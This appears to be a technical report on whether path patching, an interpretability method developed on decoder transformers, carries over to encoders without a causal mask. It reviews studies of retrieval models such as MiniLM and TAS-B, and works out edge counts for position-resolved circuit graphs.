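# Path patching in encoder transformers: what changes when attention has no causal mask

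## Causal masks, encoders and how path patching works

Path patching is a method for finding which parts of a transformer pass information to which other parts. Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all current language models. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithm a trained network runs by breaking down its computation. Researchers developed path patching on decoders, models that produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In a decoder, a causal mask limits attention so that each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. Encoders such as BERT have no causal mask, so each token can receive information from every other token.

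No step of path patching refers to the causal mask, but the papers that established the method studied only models that have one. Some of their practices, such as reading the answer off the last token, come from working with those models.

### Components and the residual stream

A transformer keeps one vector per token position and updates it layer by layer. Each vector starts as an embedding, a learned list of numbers that represents the token. GPT-2 and BERT add another embedding for the position. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream. Every component reads from it through a linear projection and adds its output back. At any depth, the stream therefore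 equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components.

That sum makes patching practical because a researcher can replace one head's output with the same head's output on another input without changing any other term.

A head moves information between positions. It uses three learned matrices to compute a query, a key and a value vector from the stream at each position. The dot product of the query at position *i* with the key at position *j* scores how strongly *i* should read *j*. A softmax turns each position's scores into weights that add up to 1. The head then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix, and adds it to the stream at position *i*. MLPs don't move information between positions, so attention is the only place where the causal mask can make a difference.

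### Attention with and without the mask

In this example, a head reads the four tokens "Ada Byron met Ada" and all its scores are equal. In a decoder, the mask sets the score for every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, so those tokens get a weight of zero. The rows below are the reading tokens, and the columns are the tokens they read.

| With the causal mask | Ada (1) | Byron (2) | met (3) | Ada (4) |
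|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ada (1)** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Byron (2)** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| **met (3)** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **Ada (4)** | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

An encoder has no such zeros:

| Without the causal mask | Ada (1) | Byron (2) | met (3) | Ada (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ada (1)** | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| **Byron (2)** | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| **met (3)** | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
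| **Ada (4)** | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The zeros block information from later tokens however many layers the model has. In a decoder, the residual stream at position 2 depends only on tokens 1 and 2 at every layer, and changing the fourth token leaves every activation at positions 1 to 3 unchanged. In an encoder, the same change can alter all four positions after a single attention layer.

With two layers, information can also go out and come back: position 3 reads token 1 in the first layer, and position 1 reads position 3 in the second. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, had to design around this. Under ordinary word prediction, they argue, two-way attention would let each word indirectly "see itself", and a model with several layers could predict its target trivially. They therefore hid some of the input tokens and trained the model to recover them, which makes BERT a masked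 language model. (This masking has nothing to do with the causal mask. One hides words in the input, the other blocks attention.)

Devlin and colleagues made the smaller version of BERT the same size as OpenAI's GPT, a decoder, so that the two could be compared, and they describe the architectures as nearly identical apart from the attention masking. The training also differed. BERT learned to fill in hidden words and to judge whether one sentence follows another, while GPT learned to predict the next word. If the two models contain different circuits, either the mask or the training objective could be the cause.

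### What an encoder outputs

A decoder gives its answer at the last token, where it predicts the next one. An encoder's output can be read at more than one position, and the position chosen determines where a path must end.

The closest counterpart of next-word prediction is predicting the word that a [MASK] symbol replaces. During BERT's training, the data generator picks 15% of positions at random. It replaces the token there with [MASK] in 80% of cases and with a random token in 10%, and leaves it unchanged in the other 10%. The model turns the final vector at each chosen position into a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. A researcher can place [MASK] anywhere in a sentence, so the evidence for the answer may be to its left, its right or both.

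For classification, BERT puts a special token, [CLS], in front of every input and uses its final vector as a summary of the whole sequence. A single added layer turns that vector into one score per class. This requires two-way attention, because under a causal mask the first token could read only itself. Devlin and colleagues caution that the [CLS] vector is not a meaningful sentence representation before fine-tuning (further training on the task), so anyone who traces paths to [CLS] is in practice studying a fine-tuned model.

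Many embedding models average the final vectors of all the tokens to turn a text into one vector, which a search engine can compare with others. Every position is then a readout position, so a head in the last layer can affect the output from any position it writes to, and there is no single end point to start tracing from.

### Activation patching and its limits

Path patching refines an older technique, activation patching. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three runs of the model. The first uses a clean input, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the activations. The second uses a corrupted input, such as "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the corrupted run but replaces one component's activation with the stored clean one. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component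 matters for the task.

Patching results depend on how one corrupts the input and what one measures. Zhang and Nanda compared adding random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens with swapping those tokens for similar ones, and found that the two methods identify different components. They recommend swapping tokens, because noise can push the model into states it would never otherwise enter. They also recommend measuring the logit difference, which is the raw score of the right answer minus that of the wrong one.

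Activation patching measures a head's total effect on the answer, summed over all downstream routes. When a researcher changes a head's output, the change enters the residual stream and can affect every later component. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) points out that the head may have changed the answer directly or by changing a later head, and that the measured effect is the same either way. Activation patching can therefore rank heads by importance, but it doesn't show how they are connected.

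Patching one head at a time can also miss heads. Zhang and Nanda used it to try to recover a known circuit in GPT-2 small, counting a head as found if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. When they measured the logit difference, they found only one of the three heads that copy the answer into the output, whichever kind of corruption they used. They took this as a sign that finding the whole circuit requires path patching, which they call "more surgical", and a lot of manual inspection.

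### The path patching algorithm

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described the known circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild*, the paper that introduced path patching. They studied indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 small should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For the corrupted input, they kept the template and replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name was the obvious answer.

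The algorithm needs a sender, which is one attention head, and one or more receivers. A receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes its output. It takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the corrupted input and store all activations.
2. Run it on the clean input and store all activations.
3. Run the clean input again, with the sender's output replaced by its corrupted value. Hold every other head at its stored clean output. Record the value that the receiver takes under these conditions.
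4. Run the clean input one last time, insert the recorded value at the receiver, and let everything after it compute as usual. Compare the output with that of the ordinary clean run.

The freeze in the third run isolates the connection between sender and receiver by blocking every route through the heads in between. Routes through MLPs stay open, because Wang and colleagues let the MLPs and layer norms (rescaling steps) recompute. Their "direct" path from one head to another therefore includes the sender's effects through the MLPs in between. In the fourth run, the receiver's altered value spreads through the rest of the model as normal, to test whether this particular connection matters for the answer.

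This swap reverses the one in the Eiffel Tower example. It puts a piece of the corrupted run into a clean run, so patching an important path lowers the logit difference. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of inputs.

They then worked backwards from the output. They took the final residual stream at the last token as the receiver, tried every head as the sender, and found a handful of heads in the last layers with a large direct effect. Some of these, called Name Mover Heads, raise the score of the name they attend to. Next they made the queries of the Name Mover Heads the receivers and found four earlier heads that steer them away from the repeated name. They continued in this way towards the input. The finished circuit (a subgraph of the model's components and connections that carries out a task) contains 26 heads. It retains 87% of the full model's performance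 when everything outside it is knocked out, a measure called faithfulness. Merullo and colleagues later followed the same procedure on the larger GPT-2 Medium and recovered essentially the same circuit.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised the method from one sender and its receivers to any set of paths from input to output. Their illustration is a network with two layers, *f*₀ and *f*₁, each of which adds its result to a running sum:

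output = *f*₁(*f*₀(*x*) + *x*) + *f*₀(*x*) + *x*

The input *x* occurs four times, once for each path through the network. Give every occurrence its own copy and the formula becomes

output = *f*₁(*f*₀(*x*₃) + *x*₂) + *f*₀(*x*₁) + *x*₀

One can test the claim that *f*₁ does not use what *f*₀ wrote by feeding the corrupted input to *x*₃ and the clean input to the other three. If the claim is right, the output does not change. More generally, a hypothesis about a circuit can be written as a list of important paths, and the experiment corrupts all the other paths at once and measures how much the output changes.

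The construction requires a graph without cycles. An encoder's forward pass has no cycles because each layer reads only from earlier layers, even though positions exchange information in both directions. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say the method applies to arbitrary functions, but they ran their experiments only on decoders.

### A worked example: induction in two layers

The standard small circuit in this literature is the one behind induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token it attends to. In "Ada Byron met Ada", an induction head at the final "Ada" attends to "Byron" and makes "Byron" more likely as the next word.

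The induction head finds "Byron" by matching the token before it, "Ada". In the minimal version, a previous-token head in layer 0 attends from position 2 to position 1 and writes into the residual stream at position 2 that the previous token is "Ada". The induction head in layer 1 builds its key for position 2 from that stream, so the key includes this information. Its query at position 4 comes directly from the token "Ada" at that position. Because the query and key match, the head attends from position 4 to position 2 and copies "Byron" into the prediction.

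This example helps explain four terms that are common in work on circuits. The QK part of a head consists of its query and key matrices and determines which tokens the head attends to. In the induction head, it matches a token with stored information about a preceding token. The OV part consists of the value and output matrices and determines what the head writes, which here is a copy of the attended token. Any head whose output raises the probability of the attended token is a copying head, whether or not it does induction. Elhage and colleagues use the term K-composition when an earlier head's output feeds a later head's keys, as the previous-token head's does here. In Q-composition, the earlier head's output feeds the later head's queries instead, which changes which keys the later head matches. In the GPT-2 circuit, for example, some heads steer the Name Mover Heads away from the repeated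 name by changing the Name Mover Heads' queries.

Path patching can distinguish these. Let the clean input be "Ada Byron met Ada" and the corrupted one "Eva Byron met Ada". The sender is the previous-token head and the receiver is the induction head's key at position 2. In the third run, the sender's output comes from the corrupted input, so at position 2 it encodes "Eva" as the previous token, while all other heads stay at their clean values. The researcher records the resulting key and inserts it into an otherwise clean model in the fourth run. The query for "Ada" no longer matches that key, so attention to "Byron" drops, and so does the score for "Byron". If the receiver is instead the query at position 4, the score doesn't change, because the previous-token head encodes "met" at that position on both inputs. The connection therefore runs through the key. Activation patching on the same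 head would have changed the key and the value at position 2 for every head in layer 1 and given a single number for the combined effect.

Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test on GPT-2 small. Two heads had a marked effect when the receivers were the induction heads' keys, and both attend mainly to the previous token. The researchers found no significant effect when the receivers were the queries.

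The two-head account is a simplification even in decoders. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested it on a two-layer model with attention heads and no MLPs. Their strict version allowed the induction heads' keys to depend only on the previous-token head, and their queries and values only on the token at their own position. It explained 28.2% of the behaviour, on a scale where 0% is no better than ignoring the induction heads and 100% reproduces the model's loss on every example. The figure rose to 48.6% when they also let the queries and values take in their own token through the layer-0 heads and made a similar adjustment to the keys. Elhage and colleagues, who first described the circuit, reported in a correction that a software bug had hidden some of the composition in their model, and that two of its induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens. An encoder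 that lacks the textbook circuit in its pure form would therefore not be so different from a decoder.

The mask still affects this example because it guarantees that the earlier "Ada" is to the left of the token that attends to it. In an encoder, a match could be on either side.

### Three views of the missing mask

Elhage and colleagues distinguish their work from research on BERT only by noting that they study autoregressive transformers, meaning decoders. Few researchers have argued directly about how the missing mask affects path patching. Researchers' views show mostly in which graph they build for an encoder, whether they keep token positions separate, and how much they claim about the circuit they find.

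One view is that nothing essential changes, because path patching needs only a graph without cycles and a pair of inputs, and both are available for an encoder. Another is that the method still works but has more paths to search, since each head can carry information between any two positions in either direction. The most pessimistic view is that the circuits become harder to interpret, because a component's position no longer limits which tokens its output can depend on.

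## The case that path patching works on encoders unchanged

Two properties of transformers support this view, and neither depends on the causal mask. The layers run in a fixed order, so the computation graph has no cycles. Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions, so holding the other heads fixed blocks unwanted movement. Researchers who study search models seem to agree, since they have run Wang and colleagues' procedure on encoders without discussing the missing mask.

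### The order of the layers rules out cycles

Path patching divides a computation into routes from input to output, which would be impossible if a route could loop. Encoders may seem to contain such loops because two positions can attend to each other in the same head, as positions 1 and 3 can in "Ada Byron met Ada".

Both reads use the residual stream from before the head ran, and both results are added to the stream afterward, so they can't form a loop. If we give each component a separate node at each token position and number the nodes by the order in which the model computes them, attention in layer 0 is step 1, the MLP in layer 0 is step 2, attention in layer 1 is step 3, and so on. A node at step 3 takes its input from the embeddings and from steps 1 and 2, at whatever positions the attention pattern allows, and never from another node at step 3. Every connection therefore leads from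 a lower number to a higher one, so no route can return to its starting node. A route can return to the same token position in a later layer, but it reaches a different node there.

A transformer's computation graph has no cycles even without the causal mask, which only removes connections, so path patching doesn't need the mask. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues rewrite the graph so that each path gets its own copy of the input, and this works unchanged for an encoder.

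### Freezing the other heads contains the change

In the third run of the algorithm, the researcher swaps the sender's output and holds every other head at its stored value. Just before the receiver, the residual stream at position *i* of a model like GPT-2 is this sum:

stream at *i* = embedding at *i* + sender's output at *i* + other heads' outputs at *i* + MLP outputs at *i*

The swap changes the sender's output, while the embedding stays the same and the other heads' outputs are frozen. MLPs may respond to the swap, but an MLP's output at each position depends only on the residual stream at that position. The receiver's input at position *i* can therefore change only if the sender's output at position *i* changed. This reasoning doesn't depend on which tokens a head may read, so it holds with or without a causal mask.

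The mask affects how many positions the swap changes. If the two inputs differ only in their last token, the swap changes only that position in a decoder, but in an encoder it can change every position unless the researcher restricts the swap. The algorithm runs either way, but in an encoder the single number it produces may combine the effects of several separate messages.

### Tracing a relevance score through MiniLM

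The most detailed application to an encoder is *Pathway to Relevance* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025), which analyzes how a search model determines whether a document answers a query. The model is a 12-layer MiniLM with BERT's architecture. It is a cross-encoder, so it processes the query and the document together. Its input is [CLS], the query, a [SEP] separator token, the document and another [SEP]. A classifier turns the final [CLS] vector into a relevance score.

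Lu and colleagues suspected that the model had learned something like BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by the words they share with a query:

score = Σ IDF(*t*) × TF(*t*, *d*) × (*k*₁ + 1) / [TF(*t*, *d*) + *k*₁ × (1 − *b* + *b* × |*d*| / avgdl)]

The sum runs over the terms *t* in the query. TF, the term frequency, is the number of times *t* occurs in document *d*. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is higher for rarer terms, so a match on "Wellesley" counts for more than a match on "is". The constant *k*₁ controls how quickly further repetitions of a term stop adding to the score, an effect called saturation. The constant *b* controls the penalty for documents whose length |*d*| exceeds the average, avgdl.

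Lu and colleagues built their input pairs from about 10,000 query–document pairs in MS MARCO, a collection of web searches, by appending one word to each document. In one dataset the word came from the query, so "Quebec is a small city in Canada." became "Quebec is a small city in Canada. Quebec." In another it was a related word, such as "Toronto", which they chose from 20 candidates generated by GPT-4o. They then inserted activations from the run with the extra word into the run without it. Inserting a component's activations raises the relevance score if that component carries information about the match.

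Lu and colleagues worked backwards from the score, as Wang and colleagues had done on GPT-2, using 2,000 random pairs from the two datasets. The four heads with the largest direct effect, which they call Relevance Scoring Heads, were all in layer 10 and are written as layer.head: 10.1, 10.4, 10.7 and 10.10. The effects of exact and related words correlated at 0.99 across heads, although exact matches changed the score more.

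In these four heads, [CLS] attends to the query tokens, and each head favors terms of a different rarity. Head 10.1 concentrates on the rarest terms and 10.10 on the most common, while 10.4 and 10.7 cover the middle and upper range. The correlation between the heads' attention and IDF averages 0.67, but three of the heads follow rarity closely and one barely does. An earlier version of the paper, *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025), gives the separate figures: 0.878 for head 10.1, 0.780 for 10.4, 0.798 for 10.7 and 0.206 for 10.10.

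Patching next into the value vectors of the Relevance Scoring Heads identified two groups of earlier heads. Heads 8.10 and 9.11 spread information within the query. In both, every query token attends mainly to one or two rare query terms, and this attention correlates with IDF at 0.781 and 0.829. The earlier version called them Contextual Query Representation Heads, and the final version mostly calls them Query Contextualization Heads.

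The other group consists of 13 Matching Heads in layers 0 to 8, including head 4.9. In these heads, a token attends strongly to other copies of itself in the input and more weakly to words with similar meanings. Their attention from query to document tokens has a correlation of 0.500 with the similarity of the two tokens' embeddings, compared with 0.132 for the model's other heads. When Lu and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 13 heads with their averages, the mean score of documents with an extra query word fell from 5.146 to −4.394. They don't report the same test on 13 other heads, so the size of the drop is hard to judge. Patching into the Matching Heads led back to the token embeddings, where the trace ended.

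This circuit is a good test of the argument because of its input order: the [CLS] token, then the query, then the document. Query tokens attend to matching document tokens on their right, and [CLS] attends to the query tokens on its right to gather information about the matches. A causal mask would set both attention weights to zero, so path patching recovered a circuit that a decoder could not run on the same input.

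Lu and colleagues also used path patching to separate the information a head moves from the positions it attends to, as in the induction example. Patching from the Matching Heads into the value vectors of the Relevance Scoring Heads changed the score, but patching into their query vectors had almost no effect. So the Matching Heads supply the content that [CLS] collects, while the information about which terms to attend to comes from elsewhere.

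The embedding matrix is the likely source of that information. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into components ordered by size, and in MiniLM's embedding matrix the largest component assigns each vocabulary entry a number that correlates with IDF at −0.71. To test whether the model uses this number, Lu and colleagues edited it for one query term. They compared a document that repeated this term, such as "computer computer computer", with one that repeated another term from the same query. When they made "computer" look rarer, the first document's score rose more than the second's, and head 10.1 attended more from [CLS] to the edited term.

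### Testing the reconstructed formula

Lu and colleagues then asked whether these parts together explain the model's scores. They wrote the circuit as a linear formula with three terms for each query token *i*:

score ≈ Σ (*aᵢ* × *Rᵢ* + *bᵢ* × *Mᵢ* + *cᵢ* × *Rᵢ* × *Mᵢ*)

*Rᵢ* is the token's rarity according to the embedding matrix. *Mᵢ* is its Matching Score, a weighted sum of the attention that the token pays to the document in the 13 Matching Heads. The product *Rᵢ* × *Mᵢ* corresponds to IDF × TF in BM25. The coefficients were fitted on 80% of the data, with queries of up to five tokens, and used to predict the model's scores on the other 20%. The predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.816, compared with 0.420 for BM25 itself.

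A correlation of 0.816 means that the formula accounts for about two thirds of the variance in the scores. BM25 is a weak baseline here, because it has two adjustable constants and uses only the text, whereas the regression uses the model's attention weights and fits its coefficients to the model's scores. The result was similar on 12 other search datasets, with a median correlation of 0.840, though Lu and colleagues fitted a new regression for each query length. The formula ranked results less well than either BM25 or the full model. It averaged 0.451 on nDCG@10, a measure of how well the top ten results are ordered, compared with 0.527 for BM25 and 0.510 for the full model.

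This test is weaker than measuring the circuit's faithfulness, as Wang and colleagues did for theirs, because the regression uses attention weights from the intact model, where every other head and MLP still contributes to them. A high correlation supports the proposed formula but doesn't show that the 19 named heads could produce the scores alone.

The evidence for the length penalty is also inconsistent. Lu and colleagues appended irrelevant sentences to documents and tracked the Matching Heads' attention. They state in the main text that attention falls as the document grows, which would fit BM25, but in the appendix they state that it rises even though the relevance score falls, and suggest that the model separates the mixed signals later. The evidence for saturation is clearer. In most Matching Heads, attention to a query term rises sharply at its first occurrence in the document and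 only slightly with further repetitions.

### Bi-encoders and the MechIR software

A bi-encoder processes the query and the document separately and compares the resulting vectors, usually by their dot product. In the first of the patching studies on such a model, *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024) used only activation patching. They examined TAS-B, which has six layers with 12 heads each and takes its document vector from [CLS]. They appended a query word to each document and found four heads (0.9, 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8) that responded to it. Inserting the activations of all four recovered the full increase in the score.

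In heads 0.9 and 1.6, the appended word attends mainly to earlier copies of itself, and those copies attend back to it. Chen and colleagues proposed that these early heads detect repetitions and pass the signal to heads 2.3 and 3.8. Activation patching can't confirm such a connection, and they named path patching as the next step. The four heads mattered for the most relevant documents and hardly at all for the least relevant. When Chen and colleagues removed query words instead of adding them, no head stood out.

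Software was another obstacle, because TransformerLens, the usual package for this kind of work, targets decoders. Parry, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended it to bi-encoders and cross-encoders in *MechIR*. At its release, *MechIR* supported activation patching of heads and whole layers, and path patching was planned. In a demonstration on 1,000 texts, Parry and colleagues found that a few heads in a cross-encoder responded consistently to added query words, while the response in a bi-encoder was spread over many heads.

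In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (August 2026), Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff modified MechIR to support path patching on bi-encoders and studied five models. They wanted to know why these models score otherwise identical documents differently depending on whether they refer to men, women or neither. Their data came from Grep-BiasIR, a set of 118 gender-neutral queries with male, female and neutral versions of each document.

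They took the final residual stream as the receiver, patched each head at all token positions at once, and let the MLPs recompute. In the six-layer DistilBERT models, the strongest effects came from heads 5.3 and 5.11 in the last layer, with weaker ones from 4.1, 4.5 and 4.10. They then patched into the value vectors of the last-layer heads and found that some of the layer-4 heads feed into them. In the 12-layer BERT model, head 10.6 feeds into 11.3 and 11.11. In MiniLM, by contrast, the effects were smaller and spread over more heads.

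The effects between heads were small, from 0.02 to 0.08 on Chen and colleagues' scale, which divides the change in score by √(1 + *g*²), where *g* is the original gap between the two documents' scores. They describe a value of 1 as full recovery of the gap, but a patch that closes the gap completely always gets less than 1. It gets 0.71 when the gap is 1 and about 0.10 when the gap is 0.1. A value of 0.08 could therefore come from a minor connection, or from a major one if the two documents' scores hardly differed.

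The table lists the method and the readout position in each study.

| Study | Models | Readout position | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | One bi-encoder, TAS-B | [CLS] | Activation patching |
| Lu and colleagues, 2025 | One cross-encoder, MiniLM | [CLS] | Path patching, after exploratory activation patching |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Five bi-encoders | [CLS] in three, average of all tokens in two | Activation and path patching |

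Catherine Chen and Carsten Eickhoff co-authored all of these studies and also contributed to MechIR. All the studies concern search models, so the evidence that the method transfers comes from one line of research and one kind of task.

### What the search studies left out

Lu and colleagues traced connections between attention heads but did not analyse what the MLPs contribute, except at the last step of the trace, where they found that earlier MLPs have minimal influence on the Matching Heads. They name the MLPs as one possible reason why their formula falls short of the model's actual scores. The missing causal mask isn't responsible for this gap in the circuit, because an MLP works on one position at a time in any transformer.

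The studies are hard to compare because they treat MLPs differently. Lu and colleagues describe freezing all activations other than the sender's and the receiver's. Wang and colleagues let the MLPs recompute, as did Chen and colleagues in their work on gender. A "direct" effect in MiniLM therefore excludes routes through MLPs that a "direct" effect in GPT-2 includes.

Lu and colleagues could also end their trace at a single position, [CLS], but embedding models that average their final vectors have no such end point. Path patching still found influential heads in the gender study's two averaging models, since the researcher can treat the final stream at all positions as one receiver. Chen and colleagues got information about position separately, by applying activation patching to different groups of tokens. In the later layers, the effect moved from the gendered words to [CLS] in a model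 that reads from [CLS], but stayed at the gendered words in an averaging model.

### Keeping the two inputs the same length

Patching requires activations that correspond position by position, but appending a word to one input makes it longer than the other. For instance, the final [SEP] in the longer input is at a position that the shorter input doesn't have.

Chen and colleagues solved this in their TAS-B study by adding a filler to the shorter document. If the altered document ended in an extra "snowfall", the baseline ended in an extra "a", which has little effect on the score. If the query word had several tokens, they could add several fillers. Lu and colleagues built on this dataset, but they don't state how they aligned their two runs, and their printed examples of baseline documents have no filler.

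Chen and colleagues (2026) handled unequal token lengths case by case. "Moms" is two tokens and "parents" is one, so they replaced "moms" with "mothers". Where the neutral version lacked a word, they inserted one, turning "9 triggers of hair loss" into "9 triggers of adult hair loss". If no replacement worked, as with "maternity" and "paternity", they padded the shorter text with "[X]".

Alignment matters more without a mask, because an appended token then takes a share of the attention at every position, not just its own. If a head attends equally to 12 tokens, each has a weight of 1/12, and adding a thirteenth reduces every weight to 1/13, whatever that token means. Without a filler, the comparison would mix the effect of the added word with the effect of a longer input. Alignment requires changing the data but not the algorithm, though copying a procedure from decoder work without aligning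 the inputs could give misleading results.

### Normalisation is a separate complication

BERT differs from GPT-2 in another respect that affects patching. Both models use layer normalisation, which takes the vector at one position, subtracts the mean of its entries and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. They apply it at different points:

GPT-2: new stream = stream + component(normalise(stream))

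BERT: new stream = normalise(stream + component(stream))

In GPT-2, each component normalises its own copy of the residual stream, so the stream itself is exactly the embedding plus all earlier outputs. BERT normalises the stream itself after every addition, which rescales everything earlier components added, so the stream is not a plain sum of their outputs.

For example, suppose the stream at one position is (2, −2, 0, 0) and a head adds (0, 0, 1, −1). The sum is (2, −2, 1, −1), and dividing it by its standard deviation gives about (1.26, −1.26, 0.63, −0.63). If the head instead adds (0, 0, 3, −3), the result is about (0.78, −0.78, 1.18, −1.18). The first two entries shrink by more than a third, even though the head added nothing to them. In GPT-2 they would remain 2 and −2 in the stream, and the rescaling would happen only inside the components that read it.

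Path patching still works under BERT's arrangement, but the researcher has to decide how to treat the normalisation steps. Freezing their outputs along with everything else would erase the sender's change at the first normalisation step, because the whole stream passes through it. Recomputing them lets the change through, but the measured effect then includes the rescaling of information from other components. A signal from layer 10 of MiniLM passes through four normalisation steps before it reaches the classifier. Lu and colleagues don't discuss these steps, but they must have let them respond in some form, because they measured effects downstream of them.

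None of this moves information between positions, so the freezing argument still holds. The absence of a mask also doesn't determine where a model normalises. OpenAI's original GPT, a decoder, normalises after each addition, as BERT does, and ModernBERT, an encoder from 2024, normalises before each component, as GPT-2 does. BERT and GPT-2 therefore differ in both masking and normalisation, and a difference between their patching results could come from either.

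## The case that removing the mask enlarges the search

Even if path patching works on an encoder, it may take more compute there, because an encoder has more connections to test. Testing every connection takes one forward pass (one run of the model) per connection, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Beyond Patching* (2026), so the compute needed grows with the number of connections.

How much removing the mask enlarges the search depends on what one counts. The number of connections between components stays the same. If each token position gets its own copy of the components, the number of connections grows by a factor of less than two. The number of routes through a sequence of positions can grow by a factor of hundreds of millions. The number of connections that can carry a difference between the two inputs grows by anywhere from a few percent to several times, depending on which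 token the researcher changed.

The numbers below without a cited source were calculated for this report from the definitions, and anyone who relies on them should recheck them.

### Connections between components

The simplest graph has one node for each head and each MLP, shared by all token positions. An edge runs from one component's output to a later component's input. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) follows the usual convention of giving each head separate query, key and value inputs, so each component has three edges to every later head, one to every later MLP and one to the final output.

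If a model has 12 layers, numbered from 0, and each layer has 12 heads and an MLP, then each head in layer *ℓ* can read from the embedding and the 13 components of each earlier layer, for a total of 1 + 13*ℓ* sources.

- **Heads:** 12 heads with three inputs each give 36 × (1 + 13*ℓ*) edges in layer *ℓ*, or 31,320 over all layers.
- **MLPs:** each MLP also reads from the 12 heads in its own layer, so it has 13 + 13*ℓ* incoming edges. The total is 1,014.
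- **Output:** the output reads from the embedding and all 156 components, which adds 157.

The sum is 32,491, the number of edges that *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports for GPT-2 small. The same calculation for CodeLlama-13B, which has 40 layers of 40 heads, gives 3,877,661, and Bhaskar and colleagues report 3.88 million.

The calculation doesn't use token positions or a mask. The smaller BERT model also has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it has the same 32,491 edges. BERT's normalisation complicates the sum in the residual stream but doesn't change the order of the components. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) takes the same approach to speech models. It derives the edges of a transformer block, whether in an encoder or a decoder, from the number of heads, and its formula doesn't include sequence length.

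Circuits in this kind of graph can be small in encoders too. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) tests two protein models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, on predicting a hidden amino acid in a sequence that contains an approximate repeat. Circuits that kept 85% of the models' performance needed 5.20% of the edges in ESM-3 and 3.29% in ESM-C. For GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues aimed for the same 85% with 1–2% of the edges. The encoder circuits use a somewhat larger share of the edges, but the models, tasks and kind of data also differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the mask.

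The component graph stays small because it doesn't distinguish between token positions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that standard circuit discovery makes a single decision about each edge for all positions together. If a head matters at one position and not at the other 127, the graph still has only one edge to keep or discard.

### Connections between token positions

When positions are treated separately, each component has one node at each of the *T* positions. The number of nodes doesn't depend on the mask, so 144 heads make 144*T* nodes in both a decoder and an encoder. Wang and colleagues counted this way when they described their 26-head circuit as 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position.

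The mask can change only the edges inside attention heads. Every other edge stays within a single token position, as in the graph that *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) builds for the decoder Gemma-2 2B. The 32,491 edges of the component graph therefore appear once at each position, with or without a mask.

In a single attention head with a causal mask, position *t* attends to *t* positions, so an input of *T* tokens has *T*(*T* + 1)/2 query-key position pairs. Without the mask, it has *T*² pairs. For 128 tokens, removing the mask raises the number of pairs from 8,256 to 16,384. The number grows by a factor of 2*T*/(*T* + 1), which approaches 2 from below as *T* increases.

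To turn pairs into edges, one has to decide how to count. Each pair involves the key and the value of the position being read, so it contributes two edges. The query belongs to the reading position alone, which uses the same query for every key, so it makes sense to count it once per position. The whole graph then has this many edges:

decoder: *T* × [32,491 + 144 × (*T* + 2)]

encoder: *T* × [32,491 + 144 × (2*T* + 1)]

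| Tokens | Edges in the decoder | Edges in the encoder | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 524,085 | 554,325 | 1.06 |
| 128 | 6,555,008 | 8,895,872 | 1.36 |
| 512 | 54,531,584 | 92,206,592 | 1.69 |

For the short sentences that most circuit studies use, removing the mask adds about 6% to the number of edges to search. It doubles the number of attention edges, but the edges that stay at one position far outnumber them.

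Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) built such a graph for decoders in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* to score edges separately at each position. They count a query edge for each pair as well as a key and a value edge, which raises the ratios slightly, to 1.45 at 128 tokens and 1.77 at 512. They report an average of about 593,000 edges for GPT-2 small on one version of the indirect object task, where prompts are about 16 or 17 tokens long. This is consistent with the formula, which gives 578,608 edges for 16 tokens and 618,443 for 17 when each pair has three edges.

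The mask matters less by this measure in larger models, because the number of edges between components grows roughly with the square of the number of components, while the number of attention edges grows only in proportion to the number of heads. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, such as Llama-3-8B, removing the mask would enlarge the graph by a factor of 1.08 at 128 tokens and 1.25 at 512.

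Position-resolved graphs have many more edges to search, but most of the increase comes from separating the positions rather than from removing the mask. For a 128-token input to GPT-2 small, separating the positions multiplies the number of edges by about 200, from 32,491 to 6.6 million. Removing the mask adds another 36%.

### Routes through the positions

Edges are single steps, and path patching is about routes made of many steps. Here the difference becomes enormous.

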